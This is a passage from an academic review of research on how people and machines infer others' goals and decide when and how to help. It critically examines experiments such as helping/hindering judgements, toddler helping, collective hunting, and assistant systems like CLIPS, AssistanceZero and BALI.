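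A large agent could help by pushing the small one towards the flower, clearing a boulder from its path or stepping aside, so no single movement identified a helper. The rival model nevertheless relied on movements alone. It predicted the goal from ten cues, such as how far apart the agents were and whether the gap was shrinking, with weights that the researchers fitted to the participants' own answers. The two models' predictions correlated with people's judgements as follows:

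| Judgement | Inverse planning | Movement cues |
|---|---|---|
| All four goals | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| Wants the flower | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Wants the tree | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| Helping | 0.86 | 0.67 |
| Hindering | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| Helping or hindering, given that it is one of them | 0.73 | 0.44 |

The movement-cue model was adequate, and slightly better than the inverse-planning model, when the large agent wanted a plant. It failed to distinguish helping from hindering, because a push can do either. It also transferred badly. With weights fitted to scenes in which no boulder moved, its predictions correlated with judgements of the boulder scenes at only 0.42. The inverse-planning model was also partly fitted to the data, since Ullman and colleagues averaged over parameter values that they had chosen because they fitted the scenes well.

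People's judgments nearly always matched the inverse-planning model's by the end of a scene, but sometimes differed earlier. In one scene, the small agent was already at the entrance to the room with the flower. The large agent pushed it one step closer and then left for the tree. People took the push as strong evidence of helping, apparently because they count even a nearly useless favour as help. In the model, the push was not strong evidence, because the small agent needed so little help that a helper could have stood still and saved the effort. Ullman and colleagues also point out that people often help with attempts they expect to fail, whereas their model's helper acts only if the other agent has some chance of success.

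Inverse planning recovers what a helper meant to do. But a child who comes along to help with the shopping may mean well and still make the trip longer. Wu, Sridhar and Gerstenberg, in *Helping and hindering as counterfactual difference-making*, argue that people also consider what would have happened without the helper. In their scenes, a red agent tries to reach a star before time runs out, and a blue agent can move boxes into or out of its way. Their model estimates blue's intention by inverse planning. It then removes blue, simulates red's journey many times with softmax noise, and counts how often the outcome changes. A weighted sum of the two gives blue's responsibility for the outcome:

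Responsibility = k₀ + k₁ × Intention + k₂ × Counterfactual

In the first experiment, 200 people watched 30 scenes. A quarter of them rated blue's intention, a quarter rated red's chances without blue, a quarter rated blue's effort, and the rest rated blue's responsibility. The second experiment had 150 people and 24 scenes in which the agents reasoned about each other, so blue could deceive red. For example, blue might pick up a box as if to clear the way and then leave it there, which forced red to turn back. Wu and colleagues compared several ways of predicting the responsibility ratings:

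| Predictors | Correlation, simple scenes | Correlation, scenes with deception |
|---|---|---|
| Intention and counterfactual | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| Intention alone | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| Counterfactual alone | 0.68 | 0.86 |
| Outcome and movement cues | 0.65 | 0.50 |

The counterfactual added little in the simple scenes and much more in the scenes where blue could deceive. Suppose blue's intention to bring about red's success scores 90 out of 100. If red almost certainly needed blue (a counterfactual score of 90), blue's predicted responsibility under the fitted weights is 87 in the simple scenes and 89 in the scenes where blue could deceive. If red would probably have succeeded anyway (a score of 10), the predictions are 67 and 45.

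These correlations test how people combine two judgements. They are weaker evidence for the planner, because Wu and colleagues took the intention and counterfactual scores from other participants' ratings. The planner's own estimates still correlated highly with those ratings, between 0.88 and 0.97.

The combined rule also describes the average better than it describes individuals. In the second experiment, it was the best fit for only 14 of the 50 people who rated responsibility. The ratings of the other 36 were best explained by intention alone or the counterfactual alone. If some people judge by intention and others by the counterfactual, their average could look like a combination. Nobody asked the participants whether blue had helped, so applying the result to help assumes that people judge help and responsibility the same way.

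In a third experiment, 100 people judged a second meeting between the same two agents, in which red always failed. Half of them had also seen the first meeting, and they held red more responsible than the others did (73 points against 44) because red had either ignored help that worked the first time or walked into the same obstruction twice. People therefore expect the person being helped or hindered to learn who is a helper and to plan accordingly. However, people who had seen blue hinder red twice were more divided about blue's intentions than people who had seen it once. This is hard to reconcile with Bayesian updating, since the second observation should have made them surer.

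### Passing until the goal is clearer

Wu and colleagues' participants could watch a whole scene before judging it, but a helper has to decide much sooner. Kumar and Steyvers (2023) studied this in *Help me help you* with 80 pairs of people, each of which played ten rounds of an online game with coloured blocks in three rooms. One player, the principal, received a secret goal from a set of 48, such as moving every blue block to room C or emptying room A. The helper did not know the goal. The players took turns, and on each turn the helper could move a block or pass.

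Suppose the principal wants all the blue blocks in room C. Carrying a blue block there brings the goal one move closer, and so does removing a green block that covers a blue one. In the researchers' example, the first move fits 6 of the 48 goals and the second fits 12, so a helper who treats the remaining goals as equally likely will give the true one a probability of 1/6 after the first move and 1/12 after the second. When principals began with a useful move, it tended to fit fewer goals than a useful move picked at random. People therefore seem to choose moves that reveal their goals even when nobody has told them to teach or demonstrate anything.

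Even so, helpers were cautious. They passed on more than 40% of their first turns and about a quarter of all turns, but passed less often as the game went on.

Kumar and Steyvers compared two models of the principal and two of the helper. The baseline principal chooses moves by a softmax over their usefulness. The pragmatic principal prefers moves that would lead a helper to give the true goal a high probability. The baseline helper calculates a posterior over goals and scores each move by its average usefulness, with passing worth zero. The careful helper does the same but is more likely to pass when the two leading goals have similar probabilities. The pragmatic principal and the careful helper matched people's first moves better than the baselines did. Kumar and Steyvers fitted the models only to first moves, so the comparison does not cover how helpers' behaviour changed later in a game.

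The careful helper's rule describes cautious behavior but doesn't explain why a helper would be cautious. In the tea-and-coffee kitchen, the value of waiting came from what the helper would learn from the cook's next step. The baseline helper considers only its current move, so it never has a reason to wait. Its failure is therefore not evidence against a POMDP planner, which nobody tested here.

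The rule may also make the helper too cautious. After the principal moves a blue block from room A to room C, six goals remain. In the researchers' illustration, the careful helper then passes with a probability of 0.976. Yet moving a second blue block from A to C would advance at least three of the six goals: getting the blue blocks into C, getting them into one half of C, and emptying A. Javdani and colleagues' robot arm would have made such a move, because it acts on what several goals have in common. The experiment doesn't show whether people pass less often when such a move is available.

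The pragmatic principal's fault is that it values being understood but gives no separate weight to progress. In the same illustration, it prefers the more informative move only slightly, with a probability of 0.007 against 0.005, whereas the baseline principal gives both moves 0.023. A model that gave weight to both progress and communication, as Fisac and colleagues' equations do, might fit better.

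Kumar and Steyvers acknowledge that helpers may also have passed because they did not know which goals were possible. This is again the problem of the incomplete list, which here affects the people as well as the model. The comparison also cannot show whether real helpers reasoned pragmatically, drawing stronger conclusions from moves that looked deliberate, because both helper models interpret the principal's moves literally.

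### When helping lowers one's own score

Helpers in the block game had no task besides helping. In *Moment-to-moment decisions of when and how to help another person*, Osborn Popp and Gureckis gave each player a goal of their own, which makes their experiment the closest of these to mutual assistance. In 314 pairs, one player gathered red vegetables on a virtual farm and the other gathered purple ones. A player's score was the number of their own vegetables that reached the barn, multiplied by the energy they had left at the end of the round. Walking used energy. Either player could carry the other's vegetables, but the instructions did not suggest doing so.

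Both players could see each other's goals, so the experiment tests when people choose to help, not how they infer goals. Players scored about 6 points less in rounds in which they helped and about 30 points more in rounds in which their partner helped them, according to a statistical model of the results. With Ullman and colleagues' utility for helping, a player would need to put a weight of only about 0.2 on the partner's score for helping to be worthwhile. Two players who helped each other would both score more than if neither helped. The estimates are associations across rounds with different layouts, so they give only a rough idea of how much helping lowers one player's score and raises the other's.

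Before collecting the data, Osborn Popp and Gureckis predicted that people would help more when walking used less energy, when they could see their partner's score, and when one player had a larger backpack. None of these conditions detectably changed how much people helped overall. The planned tests supported only one of their predictions, that the player with the larger backpack would help more than their partner.

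The immediate situation mattered more. Players were less likely to help when the nearest of their partner's vegetables was far away, and more likely when they had plenty of energy left. They also returned favours: the odds of helping were about 1.35 times as high if the partner had helped on the previous turn, and rose with the total help the partner had given so far. For comparison, simulated players who always walked to the nearest vegetable also "helped" whenever that vegetable was their partner's, but they did not help noticeably more after receiving help.

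This pattern resembles the behaviour of the Bayesian Reciprocator, an agent that values a partner's payoff more as evidence grows that the partner cooperates. It also resembles a simpler habit of repaying the last favour. Osborn Popp and Gureckis did not fit either model to the choices, and they left a planning model of their task to future work.

The rules also gave some players a selfish reason to help. Passing a turn used 5 units of energy, and the round continued until every vegetable was in the barn. Players who had delivered all their own vegetables lost points on every turn they waited, and could sometimes lose fewer by carrying their partner's. Osborn Popp and Gureckis acknowledge that players may have helped to finish sooner. A version in which waiting used no energy would separate this motive from concern for the partner.

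### Whose goal does a helper pursue?

Very young children are less likely to be calculating returns of this kind. In 2006, Felix Warneken and Michael Tomasello staged ten small mishaps in front of 18-month-olds. In the best-known one, an adult whose arms are full of books bumps into a closed cabinet, and the child gets up and opens the door. *Deciding how to help*, Gureckis's discussion of these experiments, lists what the child may have to work out: that the adult needs help, that nobody else will help, what the adult wants, and which of several possible actions would work. For example, the child could also have freed the adult's hands by taking some of the books.

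Toddlers helped much less in some of the ten situations, such as those with a rake and a chair, than in others. Sophie Bridgers and Hyowon Gweon suggested in 2018 that the children may have wanted to help in those cases but not known how. Gureckis finds this plausible but notes that missing knowledge, perception and the child's reading of the situation are hard to tell apart in such natural scenes. A helper who knows the goal and cares about it can still fail because they don't know what their actions will lead to. The models of assistance mostly leave this difficulty out, because they give the helper the transition probabilities.

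The children's motive is disputed as well. Warneken and Tomasello proposed that toddlers want the adult to benefit. A rival explanation, goal slippage, is that toddlers recognize the outcome somebody is working towards, such as books in a cabinet, and start pursuing it themselves, regardless of whose goal it was. In the helping utility, an altruistic child puts a positive weight ρ on the adult's reward, but goal slippage can explain helping without that weight because the outcome has become part of the child's own reward.

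Goal slippage differs from simply copying the adult's desire. A child who saw an adult reach for a pencil and started wanting the pencil too would keep it, but even 14-month-olds usually hand it over. If they have adopted a goal, it must be that the adult ends up with the pencil.

Much of the evidence fits both explanations. Rewards do not make toddlers help more, and in one experiment children who had received a reward later helped less. Eighteen-month-olds help as often when the adult has left the room as when the adult is present. When an adult drops a crayon and cannot reach it, two-year-olds' pupils widen, a sign of arousal. The arousal subsides as much when somebody else returns the crayon as when the child does. Both an altruistic child and one who only wanted the crayon back in the adult's hand would be satisfied whoever returned it.

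The two explanations make different predictions about what happens if the adult no longer wants the books in the cabinet. An altruistic child should stop, while a child who has taken on the adult's goal as their own should carry on. The difference also matters for designing assistants. The robot in an assistance game has no reason to finish a job that it knows the person has abandoned, but a machine that copied an inferred goal into its own objective would keep going.

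If representing an outcome were enough to make people pursue it, as goal slippage proposes, they would act on far more of what they see and imagine than they do. The explanation therefore also needs a mechanism that suppresses most of these impulses. One proposed test is to give adults a second task, which should weaken that suppression and make them help more.

### Remembering what a partner was looking for

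Adults may also take in a partner's goal when they have no immediate use for it. In *What's Yours Is Mine*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) ran three experiments with 15 pairs of strangers in each. Each pair sat at one screen and searched the same set of pictures, but each person looked for a different category, such as vehicles or clothing. A trial counted as a success only if both answered correctly, but neither could help the other search. Afterwards, the participants went to separate rooms and took a surprise test on which pictures they had seen before.

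The table gives the share of previously shown pictures that participants recognized:

| Pictures | Own category | Partner's category | Nobody's category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals and plants | 79% | 54% | 29% |
| Household objects, clothing and vehicles | 70% | 76% | 44% |
| The same kinds of object, new pairs | 84% | 59% | 41% |
| Those new pairs, three days later | 88% | 63% | 45% |

Participants remembered pictures their partner was looking for better than pictures nobody was looking for, although the tested pictures from every category had appeared equally often. They rejected new pictures from each category about equally accurately, so they were not just more inclined to say "yes" to pictures from the partner's category.

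Li and colleagues interpret this as support for the Imagined We, in which each member of a team represents every member's part. But the experiments do not isolate cooperation. Every pair had to succeed together, so the results cannot be compared with those of people who sat beside somebody working on an unrelated task. Participants might have remembered vehicles simply because they heard that vehicles mattered to somebody in the room. The researchers also fitted no computational model, so the link with the Imagined We is loose.

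The evidence that a partner's goal draws attention during the search is also mixed. If the goal does draw attention, people should take longer to finish when their partner's target is on the screen and their own is not. They were reliably slower in only two of four comparisons, though Li and colleagues say that all three experiments showed the slowing.

The third experiment tested whether remembering a partner's goal helps people take over the partner's job. After three days, the pairs repeated the memory test, swapped categories and searched faster than before. Practice alone might explain the improvement, since no group searched for its original category again as a comparison. The researchers acknowledge that the repeated test had also just reminded the pairs of the pictures.

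### Hunting one target among several

*Exploring an Imagined “We” in Human Collective Hunting* (Tang, Gong and colleagues, 2022) tested the Imagined We more directly, in a game played by 11 teams of three students. Each student steered a hunter on a screen, and the team earned a point whenever any hunter touched a stag. The computer controlled one, two or four stags, which moved faster than the hunters, so the hunters had to surround them. When there were several stags, the team normally did best by pursuing one at a time, but the players could not talk about which one.

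The researchers gave the same task to two kinds of artificial team. The reward-sharing hunters each received the team's points, learned by trial and error, and trained separately for each number of stags. The Imagined We hunters used the plan the reward-sharing hunters had learned for a single stag, and at each moment every hunter inferred from everyone's movements which stag "we" were chasing. The two kinds of team were therefore identical when there was only one stag.

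The reward-sharing teams scored less as the number of stags grew, while the Imagined We teams' scores stayed level. Human teams scored more with four stags than with one or two. Human hunters also had the largest share of long touches (contact with a stag for at least three time steps), followed by the Imagined We hunters.

Tang and colleagues conclude that people stay together through a joint commitment that shared rewards cannot supply, but the experiment supports a narrower conclusion. Chasing one stag together was a good way to earn the shared reward, so hunters who planned well for that reward would also have wanted to do it. They would still have needed a way to agree on a stag, and inference provides one. But the reward-sharing hunters may have failed partly because their training method works poorly with several targets. A fairer comparison would have been with hunters who followed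 the same single-stag plan but chose the stag in a simpler way, such as always chasing the one nearest to the team.

The Imagined We also differs from people in that its hunters gain nothing from having more stags available, because it puts all three on the same stag. The researchers suggest that two people sometimes had a stag under control while the third went after another. Bayesian Delegation allows this kind of flexible division.

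The results on commitment are less clear than those on scores. Tang and colleagues measured how widely each team spread its touches across the stags. With two stags, the Imagined We teams were the most focused, then the human teams, then the reward-sharing teams. With four, the reward-sharing teams were the most focused, according to the reported statistics. This contradicts the researchers' summary, in which reward-sharing teams were much less consistent. The measure counts only the stags that hunters touched, and hunters can chase different stags without touching them.

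A later version of the study, *Joint Commitment in Human Cooperative Hunting through an “Imagined We”*, again examined how observers see the hunt. Observers rated every member of the human and Imagined We teams as contributing a lot, including hunters far from the prey. People do not seem to equate contribution with visible contact, since a distant hunter may be cutting off an escape.

Tang and colleagues also built mixed teams in 2022, by replacing one player in recorded human games with a model hunter. The Imagined We hunter reproduced the team's pattern of touches better than the reward-sharing hunter did. However, the other two players' movements were fixed by the recording, so they could not follow the machine, get out of its way or give up on it, and the recorded stags did not run from it. The simulation therefore tests whether a model can join a plan that people have already carried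 out, but not whether people and a machine can settle on a plan together. For the later version, people hunted alongside the models live, and teams that included Imagined We hunters performed about as well as all-human teams.

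## Experiments pairing people with goal-inferring machines

Researchers have tested goal-inferring machines with people who work alongside them, with recordings of people, and with volunteers who only judge what the machine should do next. Only the first kind of experiment tests the machine as a partner, because the person can react to what it does. Many of the experiments also compare machines that differ in several ways, so a better score may not come from inferring the goal.

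### Early tests: a game, a simulated home and recorded chats

Lim, Tio and Ong (2020), in *Improving Multi-Agent Cooperation using Theory of Mind*, recruited 111 people for a cooking game based on the video game *Overcooked*. Two players had to pick up, chop, cook and serve onions without communicating. Twenty-seven people played live with a planning agent that ignored its partner's intentions, 28 with an agent that inferred them, and the other 56 played in pairs. Each game lasted 500 time steps, and a dish was worth up to 150 points, losing one for every step it took to be served.

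Both agents chose sub-tasks by a softmax rule that weighed each sub-task's value against the distance to it. The second agent also used inverse planning to infer its partner's goal from their last move. If the partner seemed to want the same sub-task and was closer to it, the agent chose another. People scored about 122 points more per game with this agent than with the simpler one (95% confidence interval 70 to 174). Pairs of people scored higher than people paired with either agent.

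The second agent therefore had two advantages, an inference about its partner and a rule for giving way. The benefit was largest in kitchens with long walks between sub-tasks, where two players chasing the same onion waste the most steps. An agent that gave way to whoever was closer, without inferring anything, might have achieved much of the same benefit, but Lim and colleagues did not test one.

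*NOPA* moved the test to a simulated home with 661 possible goals, such as setting a table for three or loading the dishwasher. A neural network looks at how the home has changed so far and proposes 20 goals. A planner predicts the person's next steps under each one, and the helper discards every goal whose predicted plan does not include what the person actually does. When no goals are left, or after 15 steps, the network proposes another 20. The helper then chooses the subgoal e with the highest value:

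V(e) = w_r × p(e) × max(L_person − L_helper, 0) − w_c × L_helper − w_m × (added disorder)

Here p(e) is the share of the remaining guesses that require e, and each L term is the number of steps one of the partners would need to achieve e. The last term penalizes moving things away from where they started, so the helper puts back a fork that nobody needs. If the remaining guesses all include plates but differ on which table they go to, the helper hands the plates to the person.

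Ten people played the main character live, over 40 trials, either alone or with one of three helpers. The full system saved them the most steps, followed by a planner that committed to the network's most likely goal, and then by one that pursued a random goal. The saving did not differ significantly from that with a simulated partner, but with only ten household tasks, the test could have missed a sizeable difference. The researchers tested the effect of removing inverse planning and the other parts, one at a time, only with the simulated partner.

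Westby and Riedl (2022), in *Collective Intelligence in Human-AI Teams*, used recorded people, and their agents inferred beliefs instead of goals. In the original experiment, 145 people in 29 teams of five discussed an art theft by text chat. Each person had one clue that everybody shared and one that nobody else had. The researchers later assigned a Bayesian agent to shadow each person, with the same clues and the same messages, which the researchers had sorted by hand into strong or weak evidence for or against each suspect. The agent keeps one set of probabilities over the five suspects for its own person and another for each teammate m in contact with that person. It combines them as follows:

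P(suspect) ∝ P_own(suspect) × ∏ P_m(suspect)^α

At α = 0 the agent ignores the teammates' beliefs, and at α = 1 it gives them the same weight as its own person's.

People named the right culprit 66% of the time and the agents 77%. The agents' weights were chosen to maximize their score on these same chats. In a further simulation, each agent forwarded messages to the teammates' agents, choosing the ones that would bring their beliefs closest to its own. Accuracy rose to 82%, compared with 79% when messages were forwarded at random, so more than a third of the gain came from forwarding any messages at all. No person read the forwarded messages, and they might not have helped if someone had, because people with more contacts did worse in the original experiment even though they received more information.

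### Inferring a goal from actions and words

People who want help usually say something, and what they say is often incomplete. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* describes a helper called CLIPS that treats words as further evidence about the goal. Its model of the person has four steps:

1. The person chooses a goal g and works out a joint plan π for both partners. As in the imagined group agent, a softmax rule covers pairs of actions, one for each partner.
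2. The person carries out their own part of the plan.
3. Now and then the person speaks. They look a few steps ahead in the plan, pick out the actions worth mentioning, and turn a random few of these into a command, such as handing over a particular red key.
4. The person puts the command into ordinary words. A language model, shown a few examples of commands and their wordings, estimates how likely each wording is.

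To interpret a sentence, the helper works backwards. It asks how likely the language model finds the sentence under each command, and adds up the results over all the commands that a given plan could have produced. The posterior is

P(g, π | actions, words) ∝ P(g, π) × ∏ P(words | s, π) × P(a_H | s, π)

where a_H is the person's action in state s. Suppose the cook in the tea-and-coffee kitchen takes one step left, which raises the probability of tea to 0.881. The cook then asks for the big mug, and the language model finds this request four times as likely under a plan for coffee. The probability of tea falls to 0.65.

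Like Javdani and colleagues' robot arm, CLIPS does not use its own actions to infer the person's goal. Otherwise, a helper that had stood still could take its idleness as evidence that the person wanted something that required no help.

CLIPS then takes the action a_R with the lowest expected cost:

a_R = argmin Σ P(g, π | actions, words) × Q_π(s, a_H, a_R)

Here, Q_π is the remaining cost of reaching the goal. In one puzzle, the person asks for "the red key" when there are three, and CLIPS fetches the one that suits the person's route. In another, the person asks CLIPS to unlock a red door. There are two, and CLIPS opens the one that leads to both gems the person might want. CLIPS uses the QMDP shortcut, so it never asks which door the person meant.

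The researchers wrote 30 puzzles, each with four gems, and 25 household tasks. One hundred people each watched 15 of the gem puzzles up to the instruction, then marked which gems the person in the puzzle might want and what the robot should do. They rated scripted scenes and never worked with CLIPS. CLIPS helped a simulated partner that followed a joint plan, which matched the assumption built into CLIPS. The table gives the results for the gem puzzles.

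| Method | Probability given to the true goal | Share of chosen help that was right | Correlation with people's goal ratings | Correlation with people's choice of help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.67 | 0.83 | | |
| CLIPS | 0.74 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| Words only | 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.83 |
| Actions only | 0.31 | 0.43 | 0.15 | 0.45 |
| GPT-4V | 0.29 | 0.39 | 0.10 | 0.11 |

CLIPS agreed with the average rater more closely than a typical individual did (0.85 for goals and 0.87 for help). The simulated partner's plans took 26% to 68% longer with the other methods than with CLIPS.

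GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that could read images, did little better at inferring goals than the 0.25 expected from guessing among four gems. It received the same rules as the human raters but saw only the last frame of each animation and had no worked examples. The model is now dated, so the comparison is weak evidence about current models. The researchers also wrote the puzzles so that context would matter. A helper that took instructions literally chose the right help at most 65% of the time, but it would presumably do better with people who say exactly what they want.

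### Building a house from an unseen blueprint

CLIPS checks every possible goal, which is feasible with four gems. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) scaled the assistance game to more than 10^400 possible goals. A person builds a house in Minecraft, a video game about placing and breaking blocks, with an assistant that cannot see the blueprint. Both players gain a point for each correct block and lose one for each wrong block. If the assistant assigns probability p to a block being correct, placing it earns an expected p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 points, so it should place the block only when p is above one half.

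A standard reinforcement learning method failed at this task. Early in training, most of the blocks the assistant placed were wrong, so it learned to place almost none. Even after extensive tuning, it built only 7% of the house.

AssistanceZero separates prediction from the choice of actions. A neural network takes in everything that has happened so far and estimates four things: which actions look promising, how many points are still to come, how likely each type of block is at each location in the finished house, and what the person will probably do next. A tree search then simulates sequences of moves, using the block probabilities to score each move and the predicted actions to fill in the person's replies. The network learns to imitate the search's choices, the improved network guides the next search, and the cycle repeats. The design extends AlphaZero, a program for Go and chess, which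 doesn't need the last two estimates because the rules of those games fix the score and the effect of every move.

The network predicts the house one location at a time, so nobody has to list every possible house. Training penalizes it according to the logarithm of the probability it gave to the true block, a penalty that is lowest on average when the probabilities are correct. This pushes the network towards the Bayesian posterior, but only for the houses and simulated people in its training. With one simulated person, the assistant built 27% of the house and cut the person's actions from 200 to 158. Switching off the search after training made no difference, so the search was useful mainly during training.

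The choice of simulated person mattered. Laidlaw and colleagues recorded five people in 18 building sessions, half with an experienced player as helper, and compared eight models of how people build. The table shows four of these models. A lower prediction error means the model assigned more probability to what people actually did.

| Model of the person | Prediction error, building alone | House built after 10 minutes | After 20 minutes |
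|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning, close to the softmax rule | 12.23 | 99% | 100% |
| AlphaZero | 6.85 | 100% | 100% |
| Imitation of recorded players | 1.89 | 41% | 71% |
| Imitation combined with search | 1.98 | 75% | 91% |
| Real people | | 80% | 95% |

The first two models build too fast and predict people badly. Imitation predicts well but builds too slowly, apparently because small errors accumulate. The combined model, called piKL, searches for good moves but favours those a recorded player would be likely to make. Assistants trained with the first two models did worst when Laidlaw and colleagues tested them with the others. The softmax rule was a poor substitute for data about people in this task, though it may be good enough for a dot in a maze.

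Sixteen people then built houses with the assistant live. Each built the same house once for practice and then four more times in random order: alone, with AssistanceZero, with a network trained to imitate a human helper, and with a human expert. They rated AssistanceZero 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, the imitating network 1.7 and the expert 4.0. They also placed and broke significantly fewer blocks with AssistanceZero than alone. Participants were impressed by how it handled corrections. When it had placed several blocks wrongly and the person broke one or two, it removed the rest.

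### Language models in place of lists and planners

A cook's possible goals are more varied than Minecraft houses, which all fit the same grid. *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2025) presents a cooking robot called BALI that starts without a list of goals. A person might ask for "something sweet and healthy" and then fetch oats. A language model summarizes what the person has said and done, proposes dishes that fit, and scores each one. The robot then looks a few steps ahead and picks the actions that best suit the likely dishes and the stated preferences, again using scores from a language model.

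BALI can also ask questions. It does so when

−Σ p(g) log p(g) > C(t) × log n

The left side is the entropy of the robot's beliefs, a measure of uncertainty that reaches its maximum, log n, when all n dishes are equally likely. C(t) is the annoyance of an interruption, which is highest just after a question and then declines. If one of four dishes has a probability of 0.7 and the others 0.1 each, the entropy is 68% of its maximum, so the robot asks once C(t) falls below 0.68. This rule is simpler than the calculation a POMDP planner would make, but it ignores how much the answer matters. A robot unsure which of two dishes the cook is making would interrupt to ask even if both begin with boiling water and the answer could not change its next step.

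In 967 simulated meals, BALI's first guess at the dish was right 57.5% of the time when it could not ask questions, compared with 56.7% for a method that inferred goals only from dialogue. But BALI made fewer mistakes, 4.9 per meal against 13.4. It also had the right dish among its top three guesses more often (98% against 90%), but most of the improvement seems to come from looking ahead rather than from better guesses. When BALI could ask questions, it asked about two per meal, which raised the accuracy of its first guess to at least 75% and reduced its mistakes to 4.1 or fewer per meal.

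The live evidence consists of three demonstrations with members of the research group who had not worked on the project. They announced each action aloud, and the robot needed 12 to 14 seconds to work out each step. In one trial it started blending when it should still have been fetching ingredients.

*Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (Mangalindan, Gokhale and colleagues, August 2026) came closer to mutual assistance because each partner had its own goal. A person and a robot arm built one structure from coloured pieces. Each had a private picture of how the structure should look from their own side, and it had to match both pictures.

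Here a language model replaces the planner in inverse planning. For each candidate picture, it lists moves that a person with that picture might make, then rates how well the person's real moves match the list. These ratings replace the likelihoods in Bayes' rule. Nobody has to write a reward function or choose β, and the robot can also use what the person says. A conventional program rejects any physically impossible move the robot proposes.

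Five graduate students worked with the robot in person. They needed 5.2 steps on average when it inferred their picture and 6.4 when it used the same planner without that inference. Everyone finished the task in both conditions. Four of the five gave up on a third version of the robot, which ran a policy trained by reinforcement learning in self-play. In simulation, two copies of that policy had finished every task in five steps. Two copies of the language-model planner finished only 60% of their simulated tasks, so the students may have done much of the coordinating themselves.

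The probabilities in these systems are no longer guaranteed to be calibrated. Probabilities are calibrated if, for example, about 80% of the goals given a probability of 0.8 turn out to be right. Bayes' rule produces calibrated probabilities when the prior and the likelihoods are correct, but a language model's rating of how well two lists match is not a likelihood. Mangalindan and colleagues show that the robot's average belief in the right picture rose with each update, but this could also happen with an overconfident robot. They leave calibrated estimates to future work.

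Their equations also appear to count some evidence twice. At each update, the language model rates the person's whole history of moves, and the equations multiply that rating by a belief that already reflects the earlier moves. In the tea-and-coffee kitchen, this would raise the probability of tea after two steps left to 0.998 instead of the correct 0.982.

BALI has a different problem. It chooses questions as if all answers were equally likely, regardless of its current estimates. Suppose the robot gives oatmeal a probability of 0.8 and a parfait 0.2, and that "warm or chilled?" gets the expected answer 90% of the time for either dish. The question should reduce the entropy from 0.50 to 0.25 on average. BALI's formula predicts 0.37 because it gives too much weight to the unlikely answer, so it undervalues the question.

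CLIPS is closer to Bayes' rule because it uses the probabilities that a language model assigns to words, but its designers had to pick older models whose probabilities were more spread out. Errors in these probabilities affect what a helper does. In the kitchen example, where the threshold for fetching a tin after two steps is 0.75, an inflated estimate of 0.8 would make the helper fetch the tin too soon.

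Besides asking, a robot can also learn more by changing the situation. Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2026), in *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition*, have it steer the task towards states in which people with different goals would act differently. They score a state by adding up, over every pair of goals, how far apart the predicted next actions are:

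M(s) = Σ D(π_i, π_j)

Here π_i is the predicted behaviour of somebody with goal i, and D measures the difference between two predictions. Pancakes and muffins both start with batter, so watching someone mix it reveals little about which they are making. If the robot finishes the batter, it can see what the person reaches for next. The planner weighs this information against progress on the task. In simulation and on physical robots, the method identified goals earlier and more accurately than the comparison methods, which included Bayesian Delegation in the cooking task. However, the method needs a complete list of possible goals and of the ways people pursue them.

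### When the person's plan is the problem

A helper that correctly infers someone's goal can still fail them if the goal is a poor one. Nakahashi and Yamada (2021), in *Balancing Performance and Human Autonomy with Implicit Guidance Agent*, studied this with 100 people who played a game live online. Each person worked with an agent to trap one of two moving targets in a maze by approaching it from both sides. One target was the better choice, and the agent could identify it much more easily than the person could.

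The researchers compared three agents, all built as POMDP planners. The supportive agent assumed that the person's choice of target was fixed, inferred that choice and helped with it. The explicit agent told the person which target to pursue. The implicit agent said nothing. It assumed that people would infer its target from its movements by inverse planning and might switch to that target, so it chose legible actions, such as setting off early along a path that made sense for only one target.

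People caught the better target least often with the supportive agent, which did what most of the helpers in this section do. They caught it more often with either implicit or explicit guidance, with no significant difference between the two. Participants felt they had more initiative with the implicit agent and found the explicit agent harder to work with.

Nakahashi and Yamada conclude that implicit guidance balances performance against autonomy. Their evidence on autonomy is one survey question about how people felt. The two guiding agents were about equally successful at getting people to the target the agent preferred, so the implicit agent may have influenced people just as much, but less noticeably. The explicit agent also put extra information on the screen, which could explain part of the difference in the ratings. The implicit method works only if people can interpret the agent's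 movements, which was easy in a maze with two targets and three starting paths.

The result means that respecting a person's goal can conflict with respecting their current plan. Everyone in the experiment wanted to catch a target and chose a particular one only as a means to that end, but the supportive agent treated that choice as the goal. An agent with a deeper model of what people want could have helped them change their minds, but it would also have had more opportunities to overrule them wrongly.

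### Which improvements come from inferring the goal

*Goal Inference Improves Objective and Perceived Performance in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Liu, Hamrick and colleagues, 2016) came closest to separating the effect of goal inference from that of good planning. People worked in real time with virtual robots to clear five or six tasks from a screen as fast as possible, and some tasks needed both partners at once. Each person clicked on a task, and their avatar travelled to it.

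All the robots used the same program to divide the tasks. The fixed robot kept to its first plan unless the plan became impossible. The reactive robot made a new plan each time the person reached a task, and the predictive robot did so while the person was still on the way. For half the participants, the predictive robot got the person's chosen task directly from their click. For the other half, it inferred the task from the avatar's movement, using Bayes' rule and a softmax likelihood.

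The predictive robot did best in both groups. Its teams finished sooner, it completed a larger share of the tasks, and people preferred working with it. Mistaken inferences slowed the teams and lowered the ratings, but not enough to remove the advantage. The reactive robot had the same planner and learned of the same choices a little later, so the benefit must have come from knowing the goal earlier.

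The size of the benefit is less certain. Liu and colleagues chose layouts where simulations had predicted that the reactive and predictive robots would perform differently, so the gap might be smaller on ordinary layouts. A program also drew the avatar's path after each click, so the robot never had to interpret a person's own movements.

Two of the other live experiments contain a similar comparison. The students who built with the robot arm used the same planner with and without inference, but there were only five of them and the difference was 1.2 steps. In the simulated home, the planner that pursued the network's best guess did better than the same planner with a random goal. That is a weak baseline, since a random goal makes the helper do useless tasks. A stronger baseline, which looked for steps that would serve many goals at once, was tested only with the simulated partner.

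AssistanceZero clearly helped the people who built with it, but the network it outperformed was trained in a completely different way. Some of AssistanceZero's help, such as digging out a foundation, also required little knowledge of the house. The strongest evidence that inferring goals improves teamwork with real people is therefore ten years old, and it concerns goals that were only a few seconds away and on a list the robot already had.

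## Experiments on what differs when a teammate is a machine

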